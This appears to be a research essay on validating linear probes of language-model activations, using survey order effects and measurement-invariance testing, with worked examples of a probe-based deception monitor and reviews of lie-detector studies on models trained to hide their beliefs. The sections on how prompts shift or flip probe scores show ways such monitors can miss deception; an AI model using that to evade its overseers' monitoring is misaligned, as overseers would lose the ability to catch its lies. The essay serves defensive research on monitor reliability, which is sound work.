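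At each stage, the earlier question can pull the later answer towards itself or push it away. Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, proposed as a general rule that information pulls a judgement towards it when people include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and pushes the judgement away when they exclude it, especially if they use it as a standard of comparison. In the dating experiments, the shared introduction seems to have led students to exclude dating.

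The direction of an order effect can also depend on how a person answered the earlier questions. Smith describes an experiment that asked people whether they agreed with six statements about alienation, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, either before or after asking about their confidence in major companies. Among people who agreed with three of the six statements, asking about alienation first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 33% to 10%. Among those who agreed with none, the share rose from 40% to 52%. These groups had only 40 to 94 people per order, so the figures are rough. But if the effects run in opposite directions, the average for the whole sample understates how much the order changed individual answers.

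### How often order matters

These experiments are famous because their effects are large, and most questions in an ordinary survey are less sensitive. Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions whose context happened to vary in a survey of Detroit. Eight showed a significant difference, compared with about six expected by chance, and Schuman and Presser judged three of the eight to be real. Smith checked 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey and found about six real effects. These studies suggest an unplanned order effect in roughly one question in 40 to 60.

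This is probably an underestimate, because both surveys usually kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed order, and closely related questions are the most likely to affect each other. Separating them with unrelated questions tends to weaken the effect, though some strong effects persist.

Researchers also disagree about the size of context effects on life satisfaction. Ulrich Schimmack writes on his website, Replication Index, that studies by researchers other than Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack found much weaker effects, often not statistically reliable. He relies on a 2005 meta-analysis he published with Shigehiro Oishi. By his account, it found that earlier questions had only a small effect on average, with no consistent pattern across studies. Schimmack is defending his own work, but his conclusion fits the low rates in the two general surveys.

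An order effect that is small on average can differ between groups. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures* that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best areas of their lives, especially when questions about those areas came before the question about life overall. A comparison of how the two countries judge life satisfaction would therefore depend partly on question order.

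### Is there a stored answer to find?

Whether an order effect is an error depends on what the question was supposed to measure. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people asked about their well-being don't report a stored opinion but form a judgement on the spot, from whatever information is accessible at the time. If people store an opinion and report it when asked, each person has one true answer, and an earlier question that changes the report has distorted it.

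The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued similarly in 1992 that people hold many considerations about political issues, some of which conflict, and answer from those that come to mind. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges likewise described attitudes as temporary constructions.

Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of admitting foreign reporters and four against, and answers from the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come to mind first, they will say yes 60% of the time. An earlier question about fairness might raise this to 80%. The closest thing to the person's true answer is the balance of considerations, not a "yes" or a "no". But an estimate of that balance from survey answers depends on which contexts the researcher includes.

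Reports of life satisfaction are fairly stable, with high correlations between answers a month apart. This is weaker evidence for stored answers than it seems. Schwarz and Strack accept that some information is always accessible, and someone who thinks of the same job and marriage each time will construct a similar answer. A second interview with the same questionnaire also repeats much of the same context.

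Order effects do not rule out stable opinions. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean* argues that people can draw on stable sources of information even if recent thoughts also influence them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much context matters. If question order affects reported life satisfaction as little as Schimmack and Oishi found, temporary information cannot explain much of the difference between people's answers.

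### Which comparisons survive

Researchers often care less about the level of an answer than about how it differs between groups or changes over time. Schuman and Presser suggested that context affects these relationships less than it affects the levels. Stark and colleagues tested this by correlating countries' results under the two question orders. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the four questions, so the order hardly affected the overall comparison of countries.

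Noël found the opposite for evaluation awareness, where rewording the prompts changed how the models ranked. One reason may be that the countries differed far more than the models did. Support for abortion when a woman wants no more children ranged from 41% in Japan to 93% in Sweden when that question came first, so shifts of up to 21 points left most of the pattern intact. Comparisons between similar countries were less reliable. Support was 80% in both Canada and one of the German samples when the question came first, but 72% in Canada and 60% in the German sample when it came second.

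Trends can also depend on question order. Schuman and Presser repeated the 1948 experiment about reporters in 1980, and Smith's counts let us compare the two years.

| Question about Communist reporters | 1948 | 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 37% | 57% | +20 points |
| Asked after the question about American reporters | 73% | 76% | +3 points |

Americans seem to have become much more tolerant of Communist reporters if the questions are asked in one order, but hardly to have changed if they are asked in the other. The margins of error for the 1980 percentages, about 7 points, are too small to explain the difference between the trends. Using the same order every time would have produced a clean trend, but which trend would have depended on the order chosen.

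### What survey researchers do about it

Survey researchers' main tool is the split ballot, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference between their answers shows the effect of the wording or order. Researchers have to plan this in advance, because they can't measure the effect if every respondent gets the same version.

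The General Social Survey used to rotate its questions across years, so the questions surrounding a given question could differ from one survey to the next. A change in the answers could then come from a change in public opinion or from the different surrounding questions. In 1988 the survey began rotating questions across three ballots within the same year, which lets researchers separate the two effects.

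Researchers also rotate or randomise question order within a survey so that one order doesn't affect everybody, but the average may not describe any actual context. Averaging the two results from 1948 gives 55% support for Communist reporters, a figure that neither order produced. The average is useful for generalising over both orders, but the separate results should still be available to anyone who doesn't want to do that.

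The usual rule for measuring trends is to keep the question wording and order the same. When a question has to change, a split ballot, which gives some respondents the old version and others the new one, shows how much of a break in the series comes from the change. Pollsters also publish the wording and order so that readers can judge whether two results are comparable.

### What carries over to activations

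Experiments on context are easier to run on models than on people. A respondent who has heard the question about American reporters can't forget it, so survey researchers give different orders to different people and compare averages. With a model, researchers can start again from an empty context each time, so they can ask the same model the same question after different earlier questions and measure how each one changes the score.

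In the reporters experiment, Smith compared people who gave the same answer about Communist reporters under the two question orders, but the order had also changed who gave that answer. With a model, researchers can avoid this problem by grouping questions by their scores in an empty context, then measuring how a given earlier question changes each group's scores. Five questions have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers can't always test every order, but they can test a random sample.

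Researchers who use a split-ballot design for probes should also look at more than the average score. A new context could leave the average unchanged but alter how strongly the scores for two concepts correlate, as in the dating experiments. It could also raise some scores and lower others. Researchers should report these changes, along with any changes in the ranking of models or the direction of a trend.

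The explanations for human answers are much harder to transfer to language models. The four stages of answering have no established counterpart in a neural network, and there is no good reason to label early layers "interpretation" or late layers "response selection". Treating activations as the model's opinion before it is edited for an audience would be particularly risky. In people, an earlier question can change how they interpret a later one before they edit their answer.

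Suppose a probe's scores for a specific and a general question became less correlated after a shared introduction, as the students' answers did. The model might have learned from human text that people avoid repeating themselves, or the extra words might have moved the activations along the probe's direction for some unrelated reason. Researchers could replace the introduction with unrelated text of the same length, and with other wordings that connect the two questions. If only the connecting wordings lowered the correlation, the first explanation would be more plausible, but researchers would still need to find out what the network computes differently.

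## Can measurement invariance be tested on activations?

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. If Germans score higher than Americans on a questionnaire about immigration, attitudes may differ between the two countries, or the questions may work differently. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, call a questionnaire measurement invariant if it works the same way in both groups, and they have a standard series of tests for this. If those tests also worked on activations, they could help researchers tell a change in the model from a change in the readout.

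### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines a score X as invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of x, w and v. Here w is a person's true level of the trait, v is the group they belong to, and F is the distribution of scores. If the immigration questionnaire is invariant, a German and an American with equally favourable attitudes have the same chance of getting any given score. Germans can still score higher on average, because more of them may have favourable attitudes.

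Nobody can observe the true level directly, so researchers assume a model of how it produces the scores. In the factor model, the score on item i in group g is

xᵢ = νᵢ₍g₎ + λᵢ₍g₎ η + εᵢ

where η is the person's level of the trait (Meredith's w). The intercept ν is the expected score when η is 0. The loading λ is how much the score rises when η rises by 1, and the error ε covers everything else that affects the answer. Researchers need several items, because they estimate the loadings from how the answers to different items vary together.

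### Four levels of invariance

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
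| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average level of the trait |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as at the scalar level |

The model shows why equal loadings aren't enough to compare averages. If α is a group's average level of the trait, its average score on an item is ν + λα. The difference between two groups with equal loadings is then

(ν₁ − ν₂) + λ(α₁ − α₂)

which reflects the trait alone only if the intercepts are equal. Different intercepts do less harm to the relationship between the trait and, say, age, because adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change how the scores vary with age. (This also requires that age is unrelated to the errors, which a test on the questionnaire alone does not check.)

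Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most studies don't test it, because comparing averages doesn't require it. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in *Measurement Invariance*, consider it necessary. Meredith argues for it because, if the errors vary more in one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of passing a cut-off, even when the intercepts and loadings are the same.

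To test invariance, researchers fit a series of models to the data from all groups at once. In the first model, each group has its own loadings and intercepts. Researchers then require the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the error variances. Each restriction worsens the fit somewhat, and researchers check whether it does so by too much.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran these tests on questionnaire answers that a language model had generated for simulated men and women.

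| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 | 520 | 0.954 |
| Metric | 1151.36 | 539 | 0.953 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 | 558 | 0.932 |
| Strict | 1455.27 | 583 | 0.931 |

Chi-square measures how far the model is from the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. By the usual rule, a restriction is acceptable if it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. Requiring equal loadings lowered it by 0.001, and also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.021. The paper therefore reports support for metric invariance but only limited evidence for scalar invariance, which makes it hard to compare the averages of the simulated men and women.

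The older, stricter chi-square test would have rejected metric invariance too. Constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 36.87 for 19 additional degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger increase less than 1% of the time. Researchers moved away from this test because in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences, but the newer cut-offs are conventions. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* notes that there is no consensus on them, and *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares many countries, allows a CFI drop of up to 0.02 at the metric level.

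### When only some items fail

Survey data rarely pass every invariance test. An item that works differently across groups shows differential item functioning (DIF). DIF is uniform if only the intercept differs, which makes scores on the item too high or too low by the same amount for everyone in a group. It is nonuniform if the loading differs, since the size of the error then depends on the person's level of the trait.

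Under partial invariance, researchers let the items that fail the invariance test have different parameters in each group and compare the groups using the rest. By convention, at least two items must have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, though simulation studies give conflicting results on whether two are enough. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that about a third of published tests reported partial invariance.

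Meredith argues that item bias probably arises because items also measure something other than the intended trait. For example, a word problem in a maths test also measures reading, so it will look biased against a group that reads less well. In a probe study, this second trait would be a nuisance variable such as prompt format.

### A proposed translation

Researchers could adapt measurement invariance tests to activations by treating collection conditions as the groups and either separately built probes or different questions as the items. This is a proposal, not an established method.

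To use probes as the items, a researcher might build six truth probes from different fitting sets and score the same 1,000 statements with each probe, once as bare text and once after a system prompt. Each statement corresponds to a person taking a questionnaire, and its six probe scores correspond to that person's answers. The statement's trait level η is how strongly the model represents it as true.

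If the items were questions, a single probe would score the model's answers to, say, 20 questions about whether it is being tested. Language models could then take the place of people, but fitting a factor model usually requires hundreds of people, and Noël's main comparison had four language models. Conversations with a single model could be used instead, and several hundred of those would be easier to collect. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers haven't agreed whether a language model should count as an individual or a population, so anyone running such a study would have to justify their choice.

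For linear probes, the intercept and loading have a simple geometric meaning. Suppose that the activation in condition g is

h = η u₍g₎ + δ₍g₎ + noise

where u₍g₎ is the direction along which the concept varies in that condition, and δ₍g₎ is a shift that the condition adds to every activation. A probe with direction θ then gives the score

θ · h = θ · δ₍g₎ + (θ · u₍g₎) η + noise

The intercept is θ · δ₍g₎ and the loading is θ · u₍g₎. A prompt that moves all activations along the probe's direction changes the intercept. A prompt that rotates the concept's direction changes the loading, which becomes negative if u₍g₎ is more than 90 degrees from θ.

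Testing invariance on activations differs from testing it on questionnaire data, partly because researchers can run the same statement in both conditions. This is like testing the same people twice, so the statistical model has to allow for correlated errors between the two runs.

A more serious difficulty is that all the probes read the same activations. The factor model treats whatever the items have in common as the trait. If all six probes respond to negation, negation becomes part of η, and the probes could pass every test while measuring the wrong thing. Meredith shows how a group difference can be mistaken for a trait, using 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he pooled the two groups, the analysis produced a fourth factor that made sense only as the difference between the sexes. Pooling activations from two templates could likewise produce a factor that represents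 only the difference between the templates.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reserves invariance testing for comparisons between groups and treats differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability, so it probably wouldn't support treating prompts as groups. That makes sense if the variants are interchangeable and the researcher only wants an average over them. But someone who says that a model is more deceptive under one system prompt than another is comparing averages between conditions, and that comparison depends on the probe working the same way in both. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues state this requirement for experimental conditions, as well as for groups and time points, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*.

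### A monitor with a fixed threshold

Suppose a monitor flags a response when a probe's deception score exceeds 0.5. The table follows two responses through three conditions. One response has a true deception level of 0.2 and should not be flagged, while the other has a true level of 0.9 and should be. The true levels are the same in every condition, and there is no noise.

| Condition | Intercept | Loading | Score at true level 0.2 | Score at true level 0.9 | Flags raised |
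|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Only the deceptive response |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Both |
| C | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.72 | Neither |

In condition B, the monitor raises a false alarm about a response whose true level hasn't changed. In condition C, the more deceptive response gets the lower score. Changing the threshold can't fix this unless the operator also knows to reverse the scores.

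The AUROC is 0 in condition C, so anyone with labelled examples from that condition would notice the problem. But it is 1 in A and B, because a shift in the intercept doesn't change the order of the scores within a condition. A weaker loading can also leave the AUROC unchanged. With an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.4, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.36, and the monitor would flag nothing even though the AUROC would still be 1.

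Pooling the conditions reveals the shift in the AUROC only if the shift is large enough to put some negative cases above positive ones. When A and B are pooled, both positive cases (0.9 and 1.4) still score above both negative ones (0.2 and 0.7), so the AUROC remains 1. If the intercept in B were 0.8, B's negative case would score 1.0, above the positive case in A, and the pooled AUROC would fall to 0.75. Plotting the scores of known negative cases in each condition would show either shift.

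Strict invariance also matters for a monitor of this kind. Suppose the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1, but the scores have normally distributed errors. For a response with a true level of 0.2, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 16% if it is 0.3, even though the average score is the same in both cases.

### A changed state or a changed instrument

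This example gives the true levels, but in a real study the researcher would see only that the score had risen from 0.2 to 0.7. Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis* that such a difference in questionnaire scores may come from a difference in the trait or in how the trait relates to the score.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Take any set of intercepts νᵢ, loadings λᵢ and average trait level α. Now raise the trait level by d and lower each intercept by λᵢd. The average score on each item is

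(νᵢ − λᵢd) + λᵢ(α + d) = νᵢ + λᵢα

which is exactly what it was before. The two accounts fit the data equally well for every value of d, so the data can't show which is right. Statisticians say that the model is not identified.

The usual solution is to assume that some items, called anchors, work the same way in every group. If an anchor's intercept and loading are the same across groups, a difference in its average score must come from the trait. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), for example, some mood ratings had to work the same way in Minnesota and China before both samples could be put on one scale.

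The conclusion then depends on which items the researcher chooses. Suppose three questions each have a loading of 1, and a new prompt changes their average scores as follows.

| Question | Score, old prompt | Score, new prompt | Intercept change if question 3 is the anchor | Intercept change if questions 1 and 2 are the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0 |
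| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Change in the model's state | | | 0 | +0.5 |

The data show that the three questions can't all be invariant, but they can't show which account is right, because both reproduce every score. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method called alignment that chooses between such accounts automatically by assuming that most items work the same way and only a few differ a lot. Here it would treat questions 1 and 2 as invariant. That would be a mistake if, for instance, both questions contained a word that the new prompt had made more prominent.

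If all three scores had risen by 0.5, the scalar model would have fitted perfectly and the researcher would have concluded that the state had changed. But an instrument that added 0.5 to every score would have produced the same data. Passing the test is evidence that the items agree with each other, but it can't rule out a shared bias.

Probes with different loadings provide a partial check. A real change in the state should move each probe's output in proportion to its loading, so a probe with a loading of 2 should move four times as far as one with a loading of 0.5. Most accidental shifts wouldn't follow this pattern. But no set of linear probes could distinguish a change in the state from a prompt that moves the activations along the concept's own direction u, because that also shifts each probe's output in proportion to its loading, θ · u.

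### Generic questions as anchors

The generic questions that Lampinen and colleagues scored before and after a conversation could serve as anchors, because a discussion of chakras has no bearing on whether sound travels through a vacuum.

Their margin score already cancels any intercept shift that affects both answers to a question equally. For each question, this leaves

λ(η⁺ − η⁻)

where η⁺ and η⁻ are the levels for the correct and incorrect answers. If the factor model holds, the margin can become negative only if the loading has changed sign or the model now represents the incorrect answer as the truer one. An intercept that differs between the two answers would also do it, for example if the probe responds to whether an answer agrees with what the assistant said earlier.

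Generic questions can fail as anchors if the context changes their representations too, as it did in the opposite-day conversation. They may also seem stable only because the researcher chose a layer where they don't change, which is a risk in Lampinen and colleagues' design. Choosing the layer using other conversations would avoid this.

The probe might also fail on one topic only. A question about sound shows that it still works for physics, but a conversation about chakras could have turned the relevant direction just for claims about chakras. Anchors from the same topic would be better, such as the fact that the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit. A believer and a sceptic would agree on that, so the conversation shouldn't change whether the model treats it as true. If the probe still scored such questions correctly while its scores for the medical claims flipped, it would be less likely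 to have failed on the whole topic.

Even good anchors can't show what the direction measures. In the chakras conversation, the assistant becomes a spiritual teacher, who would presumably also say that sound can't travel through a vacuum. Scores on the generic questions should therefore stay the same whether the direction tracks facts or what the current speaker would say. Telling these apart requires questions on which the speaker would contradict the facts, but the scores on those questions are the ones in dispute.

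A researcher who uses anchors should choose them before looking at the scores, and use enough of them to check them against each other. If one of ten anchors moves and the rest don't, that anchor is probably faulty, but if all ten move together, the researcher faces the identification problem again.

### Tests on language models so far

Most existing work tests measurement invariance on models' answers, not their activations. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave human personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Such questionnaires include reversed items, so an extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted". The models often agreed with both. To measure this tendency, the researchers flipped the scores on reversed items, then subtracted their average from the average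 score on ordinary items. On a five-point scale, the difference averaged close to 0 in a sample of about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

The models also answered a second questionnaire in the role of 100 different personas. People's answers to this questionnaire show five groups of related items, one for each major personality trait. None of the models' answers showed this structure, so the questionnaire failed at the configural level. A similar average score for models and people would therefore mean little, especially since a model that always chose the same option would score near the middle of the scale.

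In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts more systematically. They gave 13 small models five personas and reworded each of four parts of the prompt in five equivalent ways. In most models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the answer options shifted the answers more than rephrasing the persona or the question did. For many items, these supposedly meaningless changes accounted for more than half of the explained variation. Some items were much more sensitive to the prompt than others, which is the kind of difference a DIF analysis is meant to detect, although the study doesn't fit a factor model.

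No published study appears to have run the full series of invariance tests, from configural to strict, on activations. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for invariance across models, languages and deployment settings, but as a requirement for future tests of model behaviour. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a person's answers to one psychological scale in the prompt, asks the model to complete a different scale, and finds that a probe can read information linking the two scales from the model's activations. This finding doesn't establish whether a probe reads that information equally well in every condition.

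Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, wrote that the psychometric methods "cannot be applied directly" to neural networks. They studied image networks and used "invariance" in a different sense, to mean how little an activation changes when the image is rotated, shifted or resized. An activation that never changes would be perfectly invariant in this sense but would measure nothing. Their objection is also weaker for probe scores, because a factor model can be calculated from any table of scores, whether they come from people or from probes. However, nobody seems to have checked whether the factor model's assumptions hold for probe scores.

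Klein's edited reviews come closest to a direct test of Meredith's condition. They change the opinion of the food but keep the opinion of the service the same, which amounts to changing v while holding w fixed. A consistent shift in the service score is then uniform DIF. The test needs no factor model or anchor items, but it assumes that the text determines the true level. That is reasonable for the opinion in a review and much less so for what a model represents as true while playing a role.

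### Is invariance necessary?

Some psychometricians don't accept that comparisons require invariance. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that invariance tests often fail because of simple arithmetic. If almost everyone in one country answers 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale, the answers have little room to vary, so the items can't correlate strongly, as they can in a country with an average near 5. The loadings will then differ even if people in both countries understand the questions the same way.

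The same thing can happen with probes if researchers analyse probabilities. When a logistic probe's raw score rises from 0 to 2, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but when the score rises from 3 to 5, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The same change in the activations would therefore look much smaller in a condition where the probabilities were already high. Using raw scores for the invariance test avoids this artefact because they have no upper limit.

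Welzel also thinks researchers should judge a scale mainly by whether it correlates with other things as expected. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel called these correlations "external linkages" and objected that scholars dismiss useful scales because their items don't fit together well enough. For a deception probe, an external linkage might be a correlation between a model's scores and how often it lies in tests.

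In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that such correlations can be compared across countries only if the measures are already comparable. They also reject treating the values in question as formative, arguing that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason to do so. A formative measure is defined by its components, which need not correlate. An index of development, for example, might combine income, schooling and life expectancy.

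Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly, but point out that a biased scale can still show all the expected correlations. For example, adding 0.5 to every score from the monitor above in condition B does not change the correlation between the scores and actual lying in that condition, but the monitor still raises false alarms.

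Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answered with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed-ended scales produce non-invariance. This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as a difference in meaning, but the limits of the scale alone don't explain every failure, such as when a language model agrees with both an item and its opposite. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes the related criticism that the standard tests don't show why invariance fails.

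Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) show in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that scalar invariance amounts to assuming that no item favours one group more than the other items do. Researchers in other fields routinely average over differences like these. A drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and a questionnaire can likewise show an average difference between groups even if the difference varies from item to item.

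They also think that partial invariance can make comparisons worse. If different items fail in different countries, Poland is compared with Germany on one set of questions and with Austria on another. Dropping items may also change the concept the questionnaire was meant to measure. The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner likewise questioned the premises of invariance testing in 2024, and *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that it is rarely appropriate for comparing cultures.

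Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument works best when the items are fixed and define what the researcher wants to know. A developer who tracks one standard set of questions across versions of a model can report the average change on that set without claiming that every question works identically in every version. The argument doesn't help with a fixed alarm threshold, where a shift in the intercept causes errors regardless of how the average is interpreted. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still want evidence that the items are equivalent, such as a check on the translation, and they note that invariance tests usually can't detect a bias that affects all the items.

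They suggest treating disagreement between items as an additional source of uncertainty. In the example with three questions, the scores changed by 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Instead of choosing an anchor, a researcher could report an average change of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.17, calculated from the spread across the questions. With only three questions, this estimate is too uncertain to establish that the average score changed.

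## When two collections disagree, which finding is valid?

A developer who reports an average over a fixed set of questions can tolerate some disagreement between them, but an operator who stops a session whenever a score passes 0.5 can't. We therefore need to know what is being claimed in each of two conflicting findings before we ask which is valid.

Researchers use readouts to support at least four kinds of claim.

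| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | After this conversation, the activations still separate true medical claims from false ones | Every reasonable readout fails, even one fitted on this conversation |
| One model has more of a property than another | The 7B model is more aware of being tested than the 0.5B model | Equally suitable prompts reverse the ranking |
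| A monitor will work in use | The probe will catch lies in customer chats | The probe fails on a realistic sample of those chats |
| The state drives behaviour | The model refuses because it represents the request as harmful | Changing the state leaves the refusals unchanged |

One good readout is enough to show that information is present in the activations, even if many others fail to find it. When a probe is used as a monitor, one failure can matter more than many successes, because good results on ten datasets don't help if the probe fails on the one that resembles the data it will monitor.

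Whether two readings conflict therefore depends on the claim they are used to support. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, one probe almost always ranked the true value below the false one, while another ranked it correctly every time on the same activations. These results contradict each other if both scores are taken to measure what the model takes to be true, but not if the claim is only that the activations contain the true value, because one successful probe is enough to show that.

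*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on two collections of lies. Two of the detectors read activations, one reads output probabilities, and one is a language model that judges the written reasoning. When prompts led 31 models to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The three that read activations or probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they appeared to believe. Both results can be true, but only the second is much evidence about whether detectors would catch a model that hides its beliefs without being prompted to.

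A direction can be present in a model's activations without influencing its answers. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that separates true from false statements in many domains, but adding it to the activations did not make the model favour correct answers.

### Matching the conditions of use

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Scores on an arithmetic test might be good evidence for placing children in classes but poor evidence for hiring accountants. Michael Kane later turned this view into a method, in which anyone who wants to use a score lists every inference between the score and the decision, then looks for the weakest.

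The argument for a lie monitor might have four steps: (1) the score follows correctly from the activations, (2) other transcripts of the same kind would give similar scores, (3) results on test transcripts carry over to real customers, and (4) flagging every response above 0.5 catches enough lies to justify the false alarms. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on instructed lies and 0.60 on a sample of real chats, the third step fails, and the company should base its plans on the 0.60.

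Researchers rarely have labelled examples from the conditions that worry them most. Cooney established what the 13 trained models believed by reading their written reasoning. The detector that uses this reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). Cooney attributes part of that success to this way of verifying beliefs, which favoured those that appeared in the reasoning. A more realistic test can therefore still favour one detector because of how the researcher made the labels.

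A scenario can also look realistic to a researcher without the model treating it as real. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined prompts from the MASK benchmark. In one, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. In its answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

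Kane's method can accommodate these problems because it requires someone to defend each inference, but doesn't require a perfect match between test and use. Doubtful labels or an implausible scenario visibly weaken the inference to real use. The method helps less with the claim that larger models are more aware of being tested, because that claim has no single condition of use to match.

### Looking for what holds across conditions

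For comparisons between models, generalizability theory offers a more natural answer. Cronbach and his colleagues called all the conditions a researcher would accept in place of the ones used the "universe of generalization." The researcher wants to know a model's average over that universe. Two framings that disagree are both draws from it, so it makes little sense to ask which one is valid.

Two philosophers reach a related position by asking when a language model's internal state deserves to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

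- Accuracy: the beliefs we decode are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the beliefs fit together, so that rewording a statement doesn't change the verdict and negating it reverses the verdict.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can only test it on settled facts. A probe could do equally well on those by detecting what most Westerners believe or what someone could easily check online. Coherence in the probe's outputs doesn't rule out these alternatives either, since the opinions of most Westerners are also fairly consistent.

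Uniformity is most directly relevant when collections conflict. If the "true" end of a direction flips between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of decoding, even though both use the same line in activation space. The distinction matters because a truth probe is meant to read answers we don't already know, and its score is useless for that if we can't tell beforehand which end of the line means "true".

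They also admit that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to us. A model could track truth with a different method for each subject, and a reading that holds in only one subject might then be correct.

A stable result can also mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied statistical models that extract general abilities from many benchmark results. The main "ability" they found was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. A ranking of language models by awareness that held under every framing might likewise reflect size, or some general skill that grows with size.

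A weaker form of uniformity avoids some of these problems. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex statements work better at later layers. If researchers had a rule for which layer to read for each kind of statement, Herrmann and Levinstein would still call the method uniform. By the same reasoning, a direction that flips during a conversation would be usable if researchers could predict the flip from the conversation without knowing the right answers. Nobody seems to have such a rule yet.

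Nor should we ask for scores that never move. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should give a claim the probability that they previously gave it on the assumption of E:

P₁(claim) = P₀(claim | E)

A readout of belief should change when the prompt supplies good evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein do not settle how stable a belief should be within a conversation.

### Asking what causes the reading

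In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject the focus on interpretation and use. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury, regardless of how anyone uses the reading. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) gives a simpler version of the same idea, that a test is valid for an attribute exactly when it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

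A high AUROC isn't enough to meet this definition. If every lie in a test set is longer than every honest reply, a probe that responds only to length will have a perfect AUROC on that set, even though lying itself doesn't change the probe's score.

It also separates two causal questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the state moves the score, and the other is whether the state moves the behaviour. A thermometer can measure the temperature of a room in which temperature affects nothing else. Steering addresses only the effect on behaviour. It can't show that a probe measures the right thing, because adding a multiple a of the probe's own direction θ to an activation x always raises the score:

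θ · (x + aθ) = θ · x + a|θ|²

To find out what affects the score, a researcher has to change the attribute by other means, such as editing the text, and keep everything else as constant as possible.

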